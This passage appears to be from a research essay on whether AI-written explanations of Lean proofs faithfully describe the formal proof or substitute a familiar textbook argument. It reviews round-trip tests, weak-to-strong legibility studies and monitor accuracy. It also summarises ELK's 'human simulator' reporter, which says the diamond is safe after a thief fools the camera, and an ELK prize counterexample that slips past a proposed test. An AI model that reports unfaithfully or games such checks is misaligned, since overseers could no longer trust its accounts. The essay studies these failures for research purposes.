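In a round trip, a second model turns the explanation back into Lean without seeing the original file. The new proof's main lemmas should correspond to the original's if the explanation is faithful, and differ if the explainer substituted a different proof.

Researchers first used round trips on simpler material. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) had a model describe code and then rewrite the code from its description. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, did the same with logical formulas, clearing the model's context between the steps so that it couldn't use the original. An automatic prover then checked whether the new formula was equivalent to the original.

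They argue that a false pass is unlikely because it takes two mistakes. Let $p_I$ be the probability that the prose is accurate and $p_A$ the probability that the translation back is accurate. Let $p_H$ be the probability that a model translating inaccurate prose happens to arrive at a formula equivalent to the original. The probability of a false pass is then

$$(1 - p_I)(1 - p_A)\,p_H.$$

With $p_I = p_A = 0.8$ and $p_H = 0.1$, this is 0.004.

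This test relies on two things that proofs lack. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so an equivalence check can't distinguish the original from the new version, and someone has to compare lemmas and dependency closures instead. The second mistake also needn't be a coincidence, because a prover given a poor explanation still has the theorem to guide it and may repair the argument or replace it with one that suits Lean better.

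*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* describes a system whose prompt, for some number theory problems, tells the model to ignore the prose proof and check every case in the range. The Lean proof of the 1987 contest problem tries 45 values of y. If an explainer presented the factorisation of 507 as that proof, a prover with such instructions could ignore the factorisation and search over y again. The new file would then match the original, even though the explanation described a different proof.

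A faithful explanation can also fail the round trip, because translating into Lean is hard. In *ITPEval* (2026), models translated theorem statements into formal language, back into prose and into formal language again. Only about 11% of the Lean outputs passed Lean's check at either formal step, and these were statements without proofs. In Gui and colleagues' study, Gemini's translations of whole proofs were fully correct at most 26.4% of the time. ProofBridge produced a version that compiled for 37.9% of miniF2F problems, and for 87.3% when it was allowed eight attempts, but a version that compiles may not follow the prose argument.

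A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of faithful explanations and 5% of substituted ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by 5, while a failure multiplies them by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.8.

Some evidence suggests that round trips are informative when the translations are reliable. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into prose and into logic again. Rules whose two logical versions disagreed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning, by a separate automatic measure. The paper still calls agreement necessary but not sufficient, because both versions can contain the same misreading. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise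 warns that a round trip does not always reliably show whether the first translation was correct.

When the two versions disagree, their system checks the translation steps in order and stops at the first one that changed the meaning. For a proof, this means comparing the explanation with the original file before concluding that the prover made the error. The comparison requires a capable model. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at it, and the repairs worked much better when Claude Opus 4.6 did this one task instead.

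A control run can test whether the prover needs the explanation by giving it only the theorem and comparing the lemmas it produces with those in the original proof. If they match, a match after the prover is given the explanation is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

A stricter translator would also reduce the repairs. Pistis, the system by Mao and colleagues, first writes a Lean outline that follows the prose sentence by sentence, and its proof search is not allowed to change that outline. If it can't prove a step, it can try to prove the opposite or find a counterexample. It exposed at least 52 gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. A substituted proof would probably keep its own structure in such a translation, making it visibly different from the original file. But Mao and colleagues demonstrated Pistis only on Euclid's geometry, and it relies on human experts.

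## What changes when the solver is more capable than the explainer

The tests that alter an explainer's input are most informative when the explainer is able to follow the formal proof, which is becoming harder to assume. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, including new bounds on sphere packing and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found them before the company released that model. Outsiders who wanted a model to explain the Lean files presumably had to use a weaker one.

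The capability gap is the amount by which the solver's mathematical ability exceeds the explainer's. One reason to expect more substitution as the gap widens is that a stronger solver can write proofs that the explainer understands less well, while the familiar proof stays just as easy to recall. Nobody appears to have measured whether substitution increases with the gap.

### A small model of the claim

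Suppose the explainer is choosing between the familiar proof and the actual argument of the file. Before it reads any formal steps, it favours the familiar proof by odds of 20 to 1. Each formal step that it understands doubles the odds of the actual argument. After k such steps,

$$\text{odds of the actual argument against the familiar one} = \frac{2^k}{20}.$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the actual argument leads by about 51 to 1 if the explainer understands ten steps, but the familiar proof still leads by 1.25 to 1 if it understands only four. A stronger solver can lower k, the number of steps understood, by writing longer files that rely more on automation. It may also raise the starting odds in favor of the familiar proof, because it may find an argument that no textbook contains, which a weaker model is unlikely to do.

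| Illustrative case | Starting odds for the familiar proof | Steps understood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable file | 20 to 1 | 10 | Actual argument leads, 51 to 1 |
| Harder file | 20 to 1 | 4 | Familiar proof leads, 1.25 to 1 |
| Harder file with a stranger argument | 100 to 1 | 4 | Familiar proof leads, 6.25 to 1 |
| Readable file, explainer that remembers more proofs | 200 to 1 | 10 | Actual argument leads, 5 to 1 |
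| Harder file, theorem with no well-known proof | 1 to 1 | 4 | Actual argument leads, 16 to 1 |

Some steps in a proof reveal more than others about which proof it is. Euclid's and Goldbach's proofs that there are infinitely many primes both take the least prime factor of a number, so understanding only that step isn't enough to distinguish them. A step that uses a Fermat number would identify the proof as Goldbach's. In a strong solver's proof, the steps that a weaker model can follow are probably routine ones that many proofs share. If so, counting the steps the explainer understands would overstate how well it understands the proof.

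The model also assumes that the explainer acts on what it has understood. This assumption failed for the reasoning models that registered an altered condition but still solved the original puzzle.

### Reasons to doubt the claim

When the gap between solver and explainer is wider, the theorems are often harder, and a new theorem has no familiar proof to recite. The explainer can still substitute familiar proofs for single lemmas, as with the Bernoulli denominators, and a long file may contain hundreds of lemmas, each with its own starting odds. The explainer can also present a standard technique as the outline of the whole argument.

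A stronger explainer narrows the gap but may not reduce the risk, because it has also memorized more proofs in more detail. In the model above, a tenfold rise in the starting odds outweighs the eightfold effect of three more understood steps, but not the sixteenfold effect of four. The risk remains even when there is no gap, since a solver asked to explain its own Lean file can also recite a textbook proof.

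If the solver also writes a readable proof in prose, a weaker explainer has little to do. But a model can find a good proof and write it badly. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that Liam Price had given it, Physics World reported that the mathematician Jared Lichtman called the result a "Book Proof", a reference to Paul Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Lichtman also told Scientific American that the proof was poorly written.

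### Where the risk should be highest

Substitution should be most likely when a familiar alternative exists and the formal proof doesn't use it. This is the case for known theorems with new proofs and for new theorems that closely resemble known ones. Research on primitive sets, the subject of Price's problem, includes an example of each.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. Erdős measured the size of such a set A by

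$$f(A) = \sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a}.$$

Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger sum of 1/(n log n) than the set of all primes, whose sum is about 1.637. Lichtman proved this in 2022. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof by a new method. Boris Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to write a Lean version that contains two different proofs. An explainer given this file could describe Lichtman's proof instead of either proof in it.

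Price's problem, number 1196 on the Erdős list, was a new theorem that resembled known ones. The task was to show that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the set's sum is at most 1 plus an amount that tends to 0 as x grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.399. Alexeev and colleagues explain that much of the earlier work in effect repeatedly removes a number's largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1.

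The new method removes a prime power q chosen at random. From a number n, it moves to n/q with probability

$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n},$$

where Λ(q), the von Mangoldt function, is log p if q is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise. From 12, the next number is 4 with probability log 3 / log 12, or about 0.44. It is 6 or 3 with probability about 0.28 each. Every number on such a path divides the ones before it, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. The probabilities of meeting the set's different members therefore add up to at most 1, and with suitably weighted starting points this gives the bound.

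An explainer that struggled with a Lean proof of this theorem might say that the proof removes largest prime factors, because most papers on the subject do that. This explanation would have a gap. Alexeev and colleagues note that for the kind of sets suited to the older technique, the corresponding statement is false by a factor of about 1.78. An expert could find the gap by trying to complete the argument. An explanation of the 2022 theorem would have no such gap, so a substituted proof is harder to detect when the theorem is known and its proof is new.

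What counts as familiar also changes. Alexeev and colleagues describe their method using Markov chains, which are sequences of random steps, but Alexeev's Lean version uses flow networks, in which fixed amounts pass from each number to its divisors. Many of the arguments can take either form, so an explanation using Markov chains would be close to the Lean proof. But a model trained after May 2026 could take that explanation from the published paper without having followed the Lean proof.

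### The human simulator and the direct translator

The closest published argument that a wider capability gap makes faithful reporting harder concerns a different problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple situations where they know the right answers.

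Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** looks at the predicted video and gives the answer that a person watching it would give.

If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

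Christiano and colleagues argue that whether training would favour the direct translator for its simplicity depends on the size of the predictor. The human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator has to convert the predictor's own concepts into human ones, and this could become more complicated without any obvious limit, so simulating the human is simpler for a large enough predictor.

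Reciting a familiar proof resembles the human simulator. It requires only the theorem, so it takes the same amount of computation whether the Lean file has 3 lines or 300,000, while translating the file takes more as the file gets longer and stranger. Training may also fail to penalize recitation, as it may with the human simulator. If the formal proofs used in training are mostly familiar ones, an explainer that recites from memory gets the same scores as one that translates them.

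The analogy fails in some important ways. A predictor's knowledge may be stored in internal numbers that nobody can interpret, but a Lean file is text in a documented language, and anyone can print the goals between its steps. The human simulator also makes false statements about the vault, which later events might expose, whereas every statement in a substituted proof can be true. And Christiano and colleagues look for conceivable cases in which a training method fails, without estimating how likely those cases are. They also suggest that the direct translator may have an advantage because it can reuse the predictor's work. An explainer has a similar advantage, because the file already contains a complete proof.

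In an Alignment Research Center contest on this problem, some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers vary, but they don't describe what happened. When a test changes an explainer's input, the explainer could likewise give different textbook proofs for different Lean files and be wrong about all of them. The paired-proof test guards against this only if the judge can tell the formal proofs apart.

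### Strong writers and weak readers

Researchers have studied how well weaker models and people can check what stronger models write. In an early experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the models became more accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging the models' work. Late in training, many solutions were unintelligible even though their answers were right.

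The researchers then trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded the larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained the prover to write convincing wrong solutions when told to, so that the verifier would learn to catch them. After several rounds, people found the correct solutions easier to judge. The prover was less accurate than one trained only for correctness.

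Narrowing the gap between the prover and the verifier didn't always help. Training worked similarly when the verifier had used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two models were the same size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were again hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

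They also point out that legibility in their sense does not depend on how the prover reasoned. A clear textbook proof is legible even if the solver used another argument. Rewarding an explainer for prose that a weak model can check could therefore encourage substitution, while rewarding a solver for Lean files that a weak model can follow might reduce it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a model uses its stated reasoning from whether a reader can understand it. The two need not conflict, since training for faithfulness alone in that paper raised a model grader's legibility ratings by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

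A test of the gap claim has to keep the readers fixed and change the writer, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) later did in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They cut each chain off at various points and asked two small models to continue from there. They counted a chain as more useful if the small models reached the right answer more often. To keep the comparison fair, they used only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly.

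Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning. The correlation barely changed when they controlled for length. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usefulness, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
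| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

The evidence for a general trend is weaker than the reported correlation suggests. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the third-highest accuracy and the most useful reasoning. Across all 12 models, the overall ranks correlate at only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Comparisons within a model family fit the claim better. The study included two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and in each pair the more accurate model ranked one or two places lower for usefulness, though all three pairs would show this pattern by chance one time in eight.

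The larger GPT-OSS model was also harder to check. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had failed, a small monitor model judged whether each chain of reasoning was correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong chains it caught with the share of flagged chains that were actually wrong, was 0.470 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.630 for GPT-OSS-20B. It was 0.846 for DeepSeek-R1, which is more accurate than most of the other models, so training style may matter as much as ability.

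None of these experiments measures substitution. A small model that reaches the right answer after being given part of a solution may have followed that solution or switched to a familiar method.

### How experts came to understand the machine proofs of 2026

For the best-known machine proofs of 2026, a prose argument came before the Lean text. GPT-5.4 Pro autonomously proved the theorem in Problem 1196 in prose. Experts worked out what the proof meant, and Lichtman and Terence Tao shortened it. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate who has collaborated with Price, then had the proof formalized with software from Math, Inc.

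OpenAI used the same order for its ten results. Its model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument. Quartz (2026) describes a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs with no unproved steps. According to Nikolaou, OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours to find the argument for the Navier–Stokes result and another 17 to formalize it. Sothanaphan's account of Problem 728 and the paper on Bernoulli numbers followed the opposite order, from Lean to prose.

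These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can recover a strong solver's argument from Lean alone. Readers of the ten results have the manuscripts, and OpenAI also released a model's narration of its thinking for each result. But the narration is a model's account of its own reasoning, and a Lean proof written after a manuscript can differ from it, as some of the Navier–Stokes estimates did.

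Problem 1196 is the best example of experts coming to understand a machine's argument. Castelvecchi reports that earlier researchers began by restating the problem in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro worked in the problem's original language, but Tao saw that its solution implicitly connected the numbers to probability. Alexeev and colleagues made that connection explicit using Markov chains. Their final text is a human reworking of the machine's proof, and they disclose what the models and the people each contributed.

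The experts' later work shows that they had understood the method. With further help from AI models, they used it to prove a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture and to answer another Erdős question about long chains of divisors. Other researchers adapted it to polynomials and permutations. An account of the standard opening would not have led to these results, because everyone who started that way had got stuck. Successful reuse is good evidence that an explanation conveys the method, but this test requires experts and time.

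There may not be enough of either. Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that AI models could write proofs of at most three or four pages. OpenAI's ten results, announced less than three months later, average about 25 manuscript pages. Nikolaou reports that in October the company released 721 machine-written manuscripts in 373 families, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results.

### Checks that still work when nobody can follow the proof

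If neither the explainer nor the judge can follow the formal proof, the judge can't reliably match the explanation's claims to formal steps, so support and coverage scores lose most of their value. The paired-proof test fails for the same reason. Several other checks require much less understanding of the proof.

| Check | What it can expose | What someone must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Look for each theorem the prose cites in the dependency closure | A cited result that the formal proof never uses | Which library result each citation means |
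| List the hypotheses the proof term never uses | An explanation that needs an extra assumption | The explanation |
| Replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and rerun the proof | Contradictory hypotheses | Nothing |
| Search the closure for statements that immediately imply the theorem | A "new" proof that relies on an old one | The statements of library results |
| Compare the explanation with the statement-only baseline | An explanation that didn't need the file | The explanations |
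| Change one step and ask for a new explanation | An explanation that ignores the step | That step |

Nikolaou listed by hand the library statements that trivially imply each theorem, then used a program to search for them in the closures of his 19 Lean proofs. Three closures contained such a statement. He calls two proofs independent if neither closure contains such a statement or the other proof's key lemmas. This test would be useful when an explainer describes a machine's proof as a new proof of a known theorem.

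Planting a change in a formal proof doesn't require much insight into it. A program could try thousands of small edits, such as different constants, and keep those that Lean accepts. If the explanations never reflect these edits, the explainer is probably not following the formal proof.

People who can't follow a whole proof can often follow one lemma. Suppose an explainer has substituted textbook arguments for 10% of the lemmas in a long file. Careful checks of 30 lemmas chosen at random would include at least one of these with a probability of about 96%, since

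$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

This doesn't help with the outline that connects the lemmas, which is where an explainer might insert a standard technique.

All these checks are better at rejecting an explanation than at confirming one. An explanation can still misdescribe the proof's main idea even if it cites only results in the closure, needs no extra hypotheses, and changes when the file changes.

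Nikolaou also suggests using familiar proofs openly. A program would find the human proof closest to the machine's and match their shared lemmas and constructions. The familiar proof would help to explain the parts that match, and readers would know to pay attention to the parts that differ. This differs from substituting the familiar proof only because readers see both proofs and where they differ, so the finished explanation must include the comparison. If the closest human proof is of a related theorem, finding it is currently difficult, because none of Nikolaou's measures reliably detected a shared idea in proofs of different theorems.

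### An experiment that would settle the claim

The claim needs a test with one explainer, several solvers of increasing strength, and the same theorems for all of them:

1. Choose theorems that have a well-known proof and that every solver can prove in Lean.
2. Ask each solver for a proof that avoids the well-known proof's main lemma, and inspect the dependency closure to confirm that it does.
3. Have the explainer describe each file in a new conversation, without telling it which solver wrote the file.
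4. Have experts who don't know the solver either decide whether each explanation gives the file's argument, the familiar one or something else.
5. Compare the substitution rates of the solvers, and compare them again using only files of similar length and with similar amounts of automation.

The last comparison matters because stronger solvers may write longer files or hide more steps inside tactics. If the difference between solvers disappears when their files are similar in length and automation, then those factors explain it, and a solver that writes in smaller, explicit steps would reduce the problem. If a difference remains, the stronger solvers' ideas are themselves harder to convey. If explainers substitute a familiar proof equally often for every solver, but much more often for some theorems than others, then recall of the familiar proof matters more than the gap in capability between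 solver and explainer.

The experiment would need about 80 files from each solver to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in substitution from 20% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. With three solvers, experts would have to judge about 240 explanations. Using the same theorems for every solver might reduce that number somewhat.

Theorems that the weakest solver can prove may be too easy to bring out the strongest solver's unusual methods, which is a weakness of the design. A second experiment could give the same difficult Lean files to explainers of increasing strength. Each explainer would also write proofs from the theorem alone, to show how strongly it favours the familiar argument before it reads the file. This would test whether stronger explainers gain more from understanding the file than they lose by remembering more proofs.
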